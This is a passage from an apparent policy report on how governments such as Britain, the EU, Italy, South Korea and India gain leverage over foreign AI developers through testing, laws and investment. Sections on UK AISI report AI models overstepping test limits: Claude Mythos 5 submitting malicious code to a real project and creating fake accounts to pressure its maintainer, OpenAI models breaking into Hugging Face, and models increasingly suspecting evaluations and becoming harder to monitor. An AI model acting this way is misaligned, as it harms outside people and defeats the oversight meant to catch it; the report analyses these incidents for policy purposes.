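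After a test, the institute gives its findings to the company and publishes some of them. The detailed terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company may ask for cuts or a delay. The institute usually publishes after the model's release. The joint report on o1, for example, appeared on 18 December 2024, almost two weeks after OpenAI had released the model. The institute had published its first blog post about a test of a named model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only a month earlier, by which time it had tested 16 models. Customers therefore can't count on having a British report when they decide whether to start using a new model, and they never learn about some of the tests.

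### Why a company would agree

Officials told Hersey that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the institute was "world leading". The officials had reason to praise the institute, but it does have things a developer might want.

The UK AI Security Institute has skilled staff. It recruited senior people from DeepMind and Oxford and had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. It also opened an office in San Francisco. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg has called the institute the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. The institute also gives away much of its testing software, which companies can use themselves.

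Another is government knowledge. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British authority that deals with serious cyberattacks. A developer's security engineers, however good, will not normally see secret intelligence about what hostile states are attempting. A company also may not know which information would help someone attack with biological weapons. Government specialists can tell it whether a model's answer is dangerous or only sounds alarming.

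The institute can also compare rival developers' models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not let each other's staff examine their unreleased models, but both have let the institute do so. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 advanced systems, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It can tell a developer whether a weakness is specific to one model or common to all of them.

A favourable opinion from a government body that doesn't sell models carries more weight with a cautious customer than the developer's own. But the British government is also seeking investment from the same companies, which gives the opinion less weight than it would otherwise have.

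### Tests that changed the safeguards

The clearest product changes came from the work on safeguards in 2025. In September, OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, covering ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The company responded with engineering fixes, changes to policy enforcement, and more training for the filters that screen requests. Anthropic said one finding by the British institute had led it to restructure its safeguards. It had also let the institute test versions of its filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before releasing those models.

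The companies reported these repairs themselves and didn't make clear how many they made before release. Still, they described specific changes and had no obvious reason to invent faults in their own products. The institute had found problems that a company was glad to know about and could fix quickly. A company can replace a filter without changing the model behind it or stopping the launch.

### The Mythos 5 incident

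In 2026, the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, a standard test of hacking skill in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

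In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The institute discovered the incident in July and made it public on 4 August.

Anthropic could not have used this result to change Mythos 5 before release, because the model was already out in June, when the US government cut off foreign users. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's later changes, which were better containment and monitoring, along with practices for outside evaluators. Anthropic was also responding to three other incidents, in which Claude models had reached real computer systems during tests in a third party's environment.

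Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier reports on its models. The British test showed that these known faults could affect people outside a laboratory. It also led the institute and Anthropic to publish separate analyses on the same day in October.

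The institute also had to change its own practices. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. The NCSC helped, and by 1 October the institute could resume most of the paused testing, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Britain therefore could not run its most demanding cyber tests on any developer's models for roughly two months. A smaller country that founded its own institute would also need security good enough to contain the dangerous models it tested.

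### GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.2

Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release in early September 2026. OpenAI rated the model's cyber abilities at its "critical" level. On 28 September, UK AISI published an evaluation which found that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Mythos 5 had shown the same kind of behaviour. By then, customers had been using Astra for more than three weeks. There is no public sign that OpenAI altered or delayed the model because of UK AISI's findings.

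In December 2026 the institute published research on monitorability, which is how easily an overseer can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. The research included a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. Developers now commonly use one AI model to check another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works. This succeeds only if the reasoning is informative and the agent behaves in tests much as it does elsewhere.

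*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used UK AISI's pre-release tests since May to track the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems. Many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one test, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

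That figure makes good behaviour in the test less reassuring, though it does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, about three weeks before the institute published, and has announced no change to the model in response. It probably couldn't have made one quickly, because a model's tendency to suspect tests comes from its training and takes longer to change than a filter, which a developer can repair in days.

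The monitorability work may be more useful to governments than to Anthropic. It describes a trend across successive models that no company could have established as well from its own products, and it gives other countries reason not to rely too heavily on the same kind of test.

### When access stops

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 at the start of September 2026 without first submitting it to the institute. The company gave access only to a set of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access. Jones called this the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute, although Claude 3 had also come out without a British test in 2024. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the release raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models.

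The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British access to new models until the US government had tested them. The stated aim was to secure American systems first (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). Two days before the report, the companies had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which British testers were not going to get either (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026).

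A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with the British test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, unless the Americans had already finished testing it. A British official confirmed the request, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access to Anthropic's model, Stan reported.

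The White House reversed its request within weeks. American developers could again give the institute early access without displeasing the administration, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute's later work on a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 fits this account.

Nobody has explained publicly why the Americans changed their minds, so we can't assume that British diplomacy was the reason. During the gap, Britain had an experienced institute, good relations with both companies and written agreements, but these did not get it access to the models. The American request was apparently not a legal order, but after the order of June, Anthropic had little reason to find out what would happen if it refused.

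### Dangerous results and unseen models

Even with full access, the institute cannot stop a release. If it found that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, it could tell the company, alert ministers and perhaps publish a warning, but the company could still release the model the next day. The institute has not asked for more power over developers. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" but wants to help establish good practice that might later inform formal standards.

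One argument for this restraint is that a company may show more to a scientific partner than to an inspector who can block its product. The work on safeguards in 2025 depended on OpenAI and Anthropic volunteering information about their defences. A power to block releases might give British tests more influence, but it would also give companies a reason to disclose less or to release their models in Britain last. Without that power, however, the institute can secure only the changes a company is willing to make.

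The host can still use a bad test result at home. If testers learn that an upcoming model is much better at breaking into computer networks, the NCSC can warn hospitals and power companies to prepare. A few weeks' notice is valuable for this even if the company doesn't change the model. The institute and the NCSC have already published advice on how defenders can use advanced AI.

Models that stay inside a company are a harder problem, because the developer has no duty to tell the British government that they exist. The institute has said that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Axios reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was still testing them for safety. A British test just before release would have come too late to prevent that. The institute comes closest to addressing this problem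 when it checks companies' internal monitors, but it does that by invitation too.

### Other institutes and the international network

No other host has published a comparable series of tests on unreleased American models. Several have institutes of their own, and Anthropic signed a cooperation agreement with Japan's in 2025, but most of their public work concerns methods or models that are already available. The British institute has made agreements with some of these countries. The summaries from UK AISI and its early progress reports show how much they differ:

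| Partner | Date | What the agreement covers |
|---|---|---|
| France (the research institute Inria) | February 2024 | Joint work on AI safety |
| United States | April 2024 | Joint tests, shared research, shared access to models, exchange of staff |
| Canada | May 2024 | Shared expertise on testing, secondments |
| Australia | May 2026 | Good practice in evaluation, shared research findings |
| Germany | June 2026 | A joint statement on safe development and understanding risks |

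Only the American agreement mentions access to models. A partner such as Australia can learn how the British test a model and what they concluded, but it has no evident right to run its own tests. Britain probably could not grant that right, since the models belong to companies that shared them with the institute for a limited purpose.

Ten members founded the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. The founders included the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. In a joint exercise published in July 2025, members worked on ways to test AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. They compared methods again before the New Delhi summit and in Seoul in July 2026.

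Shared testing methods help a small institute a good deal. Kenyan testers could translate one into Swahili and find out whether a public model's safeguards work as well as they do in English, without having to invent the test. A company would also find it harder to dismiss a result from a method that other governments used. But none of the network's published work gives members access to unreleased models. The common evaluation framework promised in the Paris Call could spread results more widely, if its signatories build it.

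Open-weight models are the exception, because any institute with enough computing power can download and test them without the developer's permission. UK AISI has tested Chinese models this way. In 2026 it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. It also assessed the cyber abilities of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, jointly with its American counterpart. Neither the Chinese nor the American government can easily prevent such tests. However, testers usually start after the release, when other people also have copies.

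## Laws tied to market access

British testers have to ask for access to American models, but a law can require developers to provide it. The European Union, for example, can bar a company in California from offering a model to Europeans unless it meets certain conditions. Countries have long regulated imported cars and medicines this way.

A law tied to market access changes a company's behavior only if the company would rather comply than break the law or give up the market.

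### A developer's four options

When a country passes a rule on AI, a foreign developer can respond in four ways, each with its own cost:

- It can obey the rule everywhere, at a cost of G.
- It can make a separate version for that country, at a cost of L.
- It can ignore the rule and hope to get away with it. If p is the chance of enforcement, R the company's profit from the market and F the fine, the expected cost is p × (R + F). This assumes that enforcement costs the company both the fine and the whole market.
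- It can leave, and lose R.

For illustration, suppose R = 300, F = 100, L = 40 and G = 150, in millions of euros, and p = 0.3.

| Option | Cost | Rule on a product feature | Rule on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey everywhere | G | 150 | 150 |
| Make a local version | L | 40 | No such version exists |
| Ignore the rule | p × (R + F) | 0.3 × 400 = 120 | 120 |
| Leave the market | R | 300 | 300 |
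| Cheapest choice | | Make a local version | Ignore the rule |

If a country requires a product feature, such as an age check or a label on AI-generated pictures, a company can add it there and leave the product unchanged elsewhere. But suppose a French rule requires a developer to pause training at certain points and test for dangerous abilities. The developer trains one model for the whole world, so it can't pause training for France alone. Training a second model just for France would cost far more than the French market is worth. The developer must therefore either obey the rule everywhere or ignore it. If obeying costs 150 and ignoring the rule costs 120, the developer ignores it.

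The government in this example is close to getting the company to obey. If the chance of enforcement rose above 37.5%, ignoring the rule would cost the company more than 150 and it would obey. It would also obey if the fine were more than 200, or if a less demanding rule brought G below 120.

The government's influence depends heavily on whether it can really close its market. If it could only impose the fine, ignoring the rule would have an expected cost of 0.3 × 100 = 30, so the company wouldn't spend 40 on the local version. But no threat can make a company spend more than the market is worth to it. If obeying everywhere cost 350, the company would leave the market even if it were certain to be caught. A small country therefore has little chance of changing how a developer trains its models, although several countries acting together would put more profit at stake.

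Sometimes a company prefers to make a single product even when it could make two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the worldwide spread of European rules the "Brussels effect", and one of her conditions for it is that companies cannot easily divide their production between markets. Frontier training fits this condition well. A rule on development therefore protects people in every country if the company obeys it, but nobody if the company finds it too expensive. The rules most likely to succeed are those that cost little compared with the training run, such as duties to keep records, run tests and report accidents.

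Real companies don't know p. They may also worry that ignoring one rule will bring harsher treatment under the next, and they can hire lawyers and lobbyists to weaken a rule before deciding whether to obey it.

### Which models the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act is the most developed market-access rule for frontier models. It became law in August 2024, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models. These developers' duties begin when they first supply a model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if the model is free. According to the Commission's FAQ, publishing an open-weight model can count as supplying it. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it puts a model on the market there.

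The Commission uses the amount of computing used in training as a rough guide to which models the Act covers. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk", and its developer has further duties. The total includes computing used to generate synthetic training data, unless those data are public.

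The Commission can also place a smaller model in the upper group if it is as capable or as influential as the most advanced models. A developer can contest the classification with evidence that its model is weaker than those models. It generally can't contest it by citing its safeguards, because these reduce the model's risk without removing it.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the upper threshold, or of knowing that a model will pass it. The Commission expects developers to estimate whether a model will pass before they start a large pre-training run, the long first stage of training. European officials can therefore learn about a model while it is still being trained abroad, which no pledge enabled a host government to do.

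Developers can also leave the market. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* notes that a developer remains responsible for a model that another company builds into a European product, unless the developer has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU.

### What the developers owe

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models with systemic risk, Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* gives the text of the additional duties. The developer must:

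- evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay".

The developer must also protect the model and the machines that hold it from attack. The risks in question include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

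These duties go much further into development than any host had gone before, but most of them require developers to investigate, document and manage risk. The Act sets no numerical limit on how much help a model may give to someone making a weapon, and a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model. Two companies could still set different limits on acceptable risk, as they can under the Seoul pledge, but a regulator can now challenge the limits they choose.

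### Fines and the power to remove a model

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, no matter how little of it came from Europe.

The Commission can impose a fine if a company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, gave the Commission incomplete or misleading information, refused access to a model for evaluation, or failed to carry out measures it requested. The Commission must first show the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

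The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The developer then risks losing its European profit as well as paying a fine, and the risk to profit was the deciding factor in the example above. European users would also lose the model, so the Commission has a reason to keep this power for serious cases.

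### What the amendments delayed

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on schedule a year later. In between, the EU adopted amendments known as the AI Omnibus. According to the European Commission, these postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring or policing, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted during the negotiations that this delay would not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

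Models on the market before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply until 2 August 2027. The Commission treats every version a developer makes from the same large pre-training run as one model, so a model released under a new name in late 2026 may legally count as an old one and still have months to comply. Outsiders often can't tell, because companies rarely say which run a model came from.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

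The Act's duties are broad, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice with more specific instructions. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most advanced models. A company can sign the Code or show in some other way that it obeys the Act.

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, and about 26 companies were among the first to sign, Euronews (2025) reported. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google was on that list but stayed out of the Paris Call two months later.

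Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security and called other parts "overreach", according to TechInformed. TechInformed also reported that no company based in China had signed. Meta rejected the whole Code, saying that it restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

Refusing to sign the Code has less effect than refusing a summit pledge, because Meta and xAI must still obey the same law as everyone else. They lose only an agreed way to show that they comply. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and it must take their commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which may reduce the penalty for a mistake. These benefits are a much more practical inducement than the publicity from a summit, and they probably explain why several large American companies accepted the Code despite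 their complaints about European regulation.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their duties on systemic risk. Mätzler's law firm, which represents developers in the EU, had found the Office very cooperative until it sent the requests.

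Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the Commission's questions to Euractiv for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators got, what companies did with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release. The British institute has discussed the same subjects with developers for three years, but those developers were free not to answer. A company that ignores a request from the Commission can expect a second request and then a fine.

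The Commission's first difficult cases were two accidents from the summer of 2026. In one, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and in the other, Anthropic's models reached three outside organisations in similar incidents. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

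The questions then became more detailed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. The Commission also asked whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after enforcement began, the EU had obtained answers that it could not have compelled through a pledge, but the two cases had not led to a fine or a compulsory change to a model.

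### Does the Act apply to testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic have a serious legal defence, because both accidents happened during testing. The Act doesn't cover models that companies develop and use solely for scientific research. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Lawyers quoted in October thought this meant the Commission had no authority over the tests.

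The Commission could reply that the Act explicitly requires developers to deal with risks from the "development" of a model. If a company was testing a new version of a model it already sold in Europe, and both versions came from the same pre-training run, the Commission could say that the duties already applied. A model a company uses only internally may also count as on the market if it affects the rights of people in the EU. This may be one reason officials asked whether the attacks had hit any European organisations.

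People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the accidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the courts agreed, European law would influence how companies run dangerous tests in the United States. Otherwise, a developer could cause serious damage with an unreleased model and have no obligations to the Commission under this Act until it decided to sell the model in Europe. The companies' home governments would then have to deal with much of the danger before release.

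### How likely is enforcement?

A large fine has little effect if a company doesn't expect to pay it. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare.

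Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years", and that such a small staff should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This advice is sensible because about a dozen developers account for most of the risk that the upper tier of duties addresses. A regulator that sent the same questionnaire to every company would use up its experts' time on models that pose little danger.

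The Office also depends heavily on what companies tell it. In November, civil society groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, wrote to European leaders that the most demanding duties relied on developers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results independently. An official can ask OpenAI how much computing power a training run used, but would struggle to detect a false answer without access to the data centre or its records.

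The power to demand access to a model should help. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Virkkunen said such access would become mandatory "where necessary" from August 2026. Before then, Anthropic had offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, but could have withdrawn the offer. Even now, Washington could order a company not to hand over a model, and the Commission might hesitate to fine the company for obeying.

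American hostility to European digital rules may also make officials more cautious, though they have not abandoned the cases so far.

### What companies changed

Most of the visible changes are in what companies document and report. Signatories of the Code must give the AI Office a safety framework. The AI Office says that since August 2025 it has received information from developers and held technical discussions to improve how they assess and reduce risks. It hasn't published enough about these discussions for outsiders to judge how much changed as a result.

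Incident reporting has had an awkward start. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act. But Brando Benifei, who steered the law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026).

Companies have been especially slow to describe their training data. Euractiv found that, a year after the duty began, many had given only a cursory summary or none. In August 2026 the Commission questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, including those that had not published the required form. The small expense of writing a summary can't explain the delay. Companies may have feared that an honest summary would help copyright owners sue them or show rivals how they had built their models. No fines were possible until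 August 2026, so they risked little by waiting.

There is no clear public case of a developer stopping a training run or giving up a frontier model because of the Act. This is what we would expect from the cost comparison. Companies have taken the cheaper steps that don't require a different model, and they have carried out some of those only partly.

### Products delayed or withheld in Europe

Companies have brought several AI products to Europe late, and one of them kept some models out altogether.

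| Product | First launch | What happened in the EU | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | Arrived in July 2023 | Privacy |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | Arrived in March 2025 with fewer functions | Use of Europeans' posts for training |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images as well as text | September 2024 | Licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | Meta cited unpredictable regulation |
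| Apple Intelligence for iPhones | October 2024 | Arrived in spring 2025 | Competition rules |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | Arrived in February 2025 | OpenAI named no specific law |

All of these decisions came before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. Companies mostly blamed laws on personal data and competition, so the decisions are poor evidence that safety rules drive AI out of Europe. They do show that a developer will sometimes do without 450 million potential customers for months.

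The delays could lead developers to change their services. Google postponed Bard's European launch after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had not received enough information, and then added explanations and privacy controls before launching there. Google could make these changes to the service without training a different model.

Meta's Llama licence comes closer to a market exit. Its terms denied Europeans the right to use the models directly, although they could still use products that other companies had built on them. Meta charged nothing for the weights, so it lost no sales by withholding them. R is small for such a company, so a threat to its European market has little force.

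A company may also delay a launch because it lacks computing capacity or wants to test demand first, and blaming regulation can help its lobbying. Only the company knows how much of the delay the law caused.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy acted against ChatGPT long before anyone could enforce the AI Act. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models, and that it didn't check users' ages. A recent leak of users' data added to the Garante's concerns.

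OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within a day or so of the Garante's order. In April the Garante listed its conditions for the service's return, and ChatGPT was back on 28 April. By then OpenAI had expanded its privacy notice, added an age check for Italian users, and given Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training. That week it also gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training. The Italian order may have hastened this last change, but OpenAI could have been planning it anyway.

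OpenAI left Italy and returned within four weeks with a local version, which did not require retraining the model. Italy alone was not a huge market, but its privacy regulator, the Garante, was enforcing a law that applied across the EU, and other European authorities had begun to ask questions. OpenAI had to consider what would happen if they followed Italy.

The Garante tried again with the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, after the company's chatbot suddenly became popular. It asked DeepSeek what data the company collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but many people could still reach the chatbot through its website, and anyone could download the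 model's weights elsewhere.

The same authority applied the same law in both cases, but DeepSeek had no Italian office, earned little or nothing from Italian users and did not accept that it had to answer the Garante. The Garante's most effective help came from the app stores, which belonged to two American companies that did a lot of business in Italy. A government may get further by acting through a local intermediary than by sending orders to a developer in Hangzhou, although no intermediary can recall an open-weight model.

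### South Korea's local representative

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies without an address in the country to name a local representative. A company counts as large if it has worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), AI service sales in Korea of at least 10 billion won, or an average of a million Korean users a day. When the law took effect, officials expected the requirement to cover Google and OpenAI. The representative gives the ministry someone in Korea to question and to serve with official papers.

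The Act also requires developers to identify, assess and reduce safety risks throughout the life of any model trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold.

The fine for failing to appoint a representative is at most 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The penalty is trivial for a company the size of Google, but compliance is just as cheap, because a developer that sells widely in Korea probably has staff or lawyers there already. Developers are therefore likely to appoint representatives, but their compliance won't show that the same fines could make a developer change an expensive training run.

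An earlier case under Korean privacy law is more encouraging. In February 2025, the privacy regulator got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app. DeepSeek appointed a Korean agent, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and changed its privacy policy. Downloads resumed in late April. DeepSeek had earlier told Italy that Italian law did not apply to it, and market size can't explain why it cooperated with South Korea, which has fewer people. It may have been better prepared by February, or the Korean regulator may have offered an easier way to return to the market.

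### India's approval rule

On 1 March 2024, India's technology ministry advised online platforms to obtain the government's "explicit permission" before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Google's Gemini chatbot had recently angered officials with an unflattering answer about Narendra Modi. Read literally, the advisory gave India the power to approve or refuse models before release, a power neither the EU nor South Korea has.

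Developers and investors immediately complained, and the minister responsible, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said within days that the advisory applied to large platforms and not to start-ups. On 15 March the ministry issued a new advisory that dropped the permission requirement and asked companies to warn users that the models' output might be unreliable.

India had several times as many people as the EU, and American developers were eager to do business there. But the ministry had based its demand on rules for online platforms, written before chatbots were common, and it was unclear whether an advisory was legally binding. The ministry had no published test for an unreliable model, no office ready to examine one and no deadline for giving an answer. A company could reasonably expect the government to give way before punishing anyone, so the probability of punishment, p, was close to zero.

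### Market size and legal readiness

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, got OpenAI to change its service in four weeks. It had a law that clearly covered personal data, experience enforcing it, and a list of steps the company could take to return to the market. India had a larger market but no comparable law, and it dropped its demand after two weeks. A company loses more revenue by leaving a large market, but that matters little if it doubts the government will act.

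A regulator with a good law in place can still fail against a company that has no local assets and little local revenue, as the DeepSeek case in Italy showed. A duty to appoint a representative helps only if the company values the market enough to comply, or if app stores and other local businesses can cut off its access to customers.

The EU has a large market and a detailed law, and it can threaten a developer with far more than Italy, South Korea or India could. But it still lacks a case in which those powers changed how a company trained or tested a model before release. Investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could provide one if the Commission opens them and the research exemption doesn't obstruct them.

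## Investment, government contracts and public pressure

A government without an AI law, or with one it can't yet enforce, can still offer or refuse a developer something it wants, or embarrass the company in public. These steps can take only weeks, while the EU took years to pass its AI Act and begin enforcing it. India, France and the United Kingdom have mostly offered rewards. Australia's dealings with OpenAI in 2026 show how publicity can add to a government's influence.

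### What a government can offer or withhold

Developers need land with a large supply of electricity. A big data centre can use as much power as a city, and connecting one to the grid often takes years. A government can speed up the connection, set aside a site or offer tax breaks. It can also buy AI services for ministries and hospitals, share public data that companies can't get elsewhere, or pay its universities to do research with a developer.

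How much influence such an offer gives depends on the company's next-best choice. Suppose a site in Normandy would save a developer €300 million compared with the best alternative, in Norway. The developer would still build in Normandy if France attached a safety condition that cost it €100 million, but would choose Norway if the condition cost €400 million. The total investment hardly matters, because even a €10 billion data centre gives France almost no leverage if Norway is nearly as good.

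A government's bargaining power also depends on whether the company has already built. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described what became known as the obsolescing bargain. A foreign company can make countries compete for a mine before building it, but can't move it afterwards, so the host government can then demand more. This applies only partly to data centres. The building and the grid connection stay, but the chips, which cost the most, lose much of their value within a few years, and the company can install the next generation somewhere else. A government that changes the terms after construction may also deter other investors.

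The host government's influence also depends on what a company does in the data centre. Companies use many data centres mainly to answer customers' requests. If a company trains a frontier model in the host country, the government gains legal authority over a part of development that normally takes place in the home country.

### Investment around the New Delhi and Paris summits

Estimates of the investment announced around the New Delhi summit in February 2026 exceeded $200 billion. Most of this came from two Indian conglomerates, neither of which is a frontier developer. Reliance promised $110 billion over seven years, and Adani promised $100 billion by 2035. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had already announced large investments in India in the last months of 2025. OpenAI was mainly a customer, agreeing to use data centres planned by the Tata group.

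The total therefore greatly overstates the Indian government's bargaining power, because the government had little basis for asking OpenAI for safety tests in return for money from Adani.

Two weeks before the summit, India proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud companies that serve the world from Indian data centres. To qualify, the companies would have to sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller. India was evidently willing to attach conditions to such offers, but this one protected its tax revenue and was unrelated to model safety. The companies' pledges on usage data and languages were voluntary and separate from the tax proposal.

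France did much the same a year earlier. On the eve of the Paris summit, President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI. The largest parts were €30–50 billion from the United Arab Emirates for a data-centre campus and €20 billion from the Canadian investment company Brookfield. France offered 35 sites for data centres and plenty of nuclear electricity. The announcements included no conditions on how anyone using the sites would test models or report accidents.

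A condition on the investors would not automatically have bound the developers who later rented the computers. France could have dealt with this by requiring every tenant that trained a frontier model to notify the French AI institute, INESIA, beforehand. This would have been easy for developers to do, and France would have learned about some training runs early. But an investor comparing France with Norway might have taken the rule as a sign of more to come.

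Announcing these investment totals also puts pressure on governments, because the sums are plans that companies can reduce or cancel. After a president has told the country to expect €109 billion, a company that postpones its share embarrasses the president.

### The British agreements

The British government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. The memorandums, which are not legally binding, cover subjects such as using AI in public services and investing in infrastructure.

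Both memoranda mention work with the AI Security Institute, so safety is at least part of the relationship. But they don't make a contract, a site or access to public data depend on a test result, and they set no penalty for a company that stops cooperating. When the White House asked the companies in September 2026 to keep new models from British testers, Britain could not name any benefit that they would automatically lose by agreeing.

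British MPs had begun to question this approach shortly before. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, wrote to the AI minister about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what companies had to report after such incidents.

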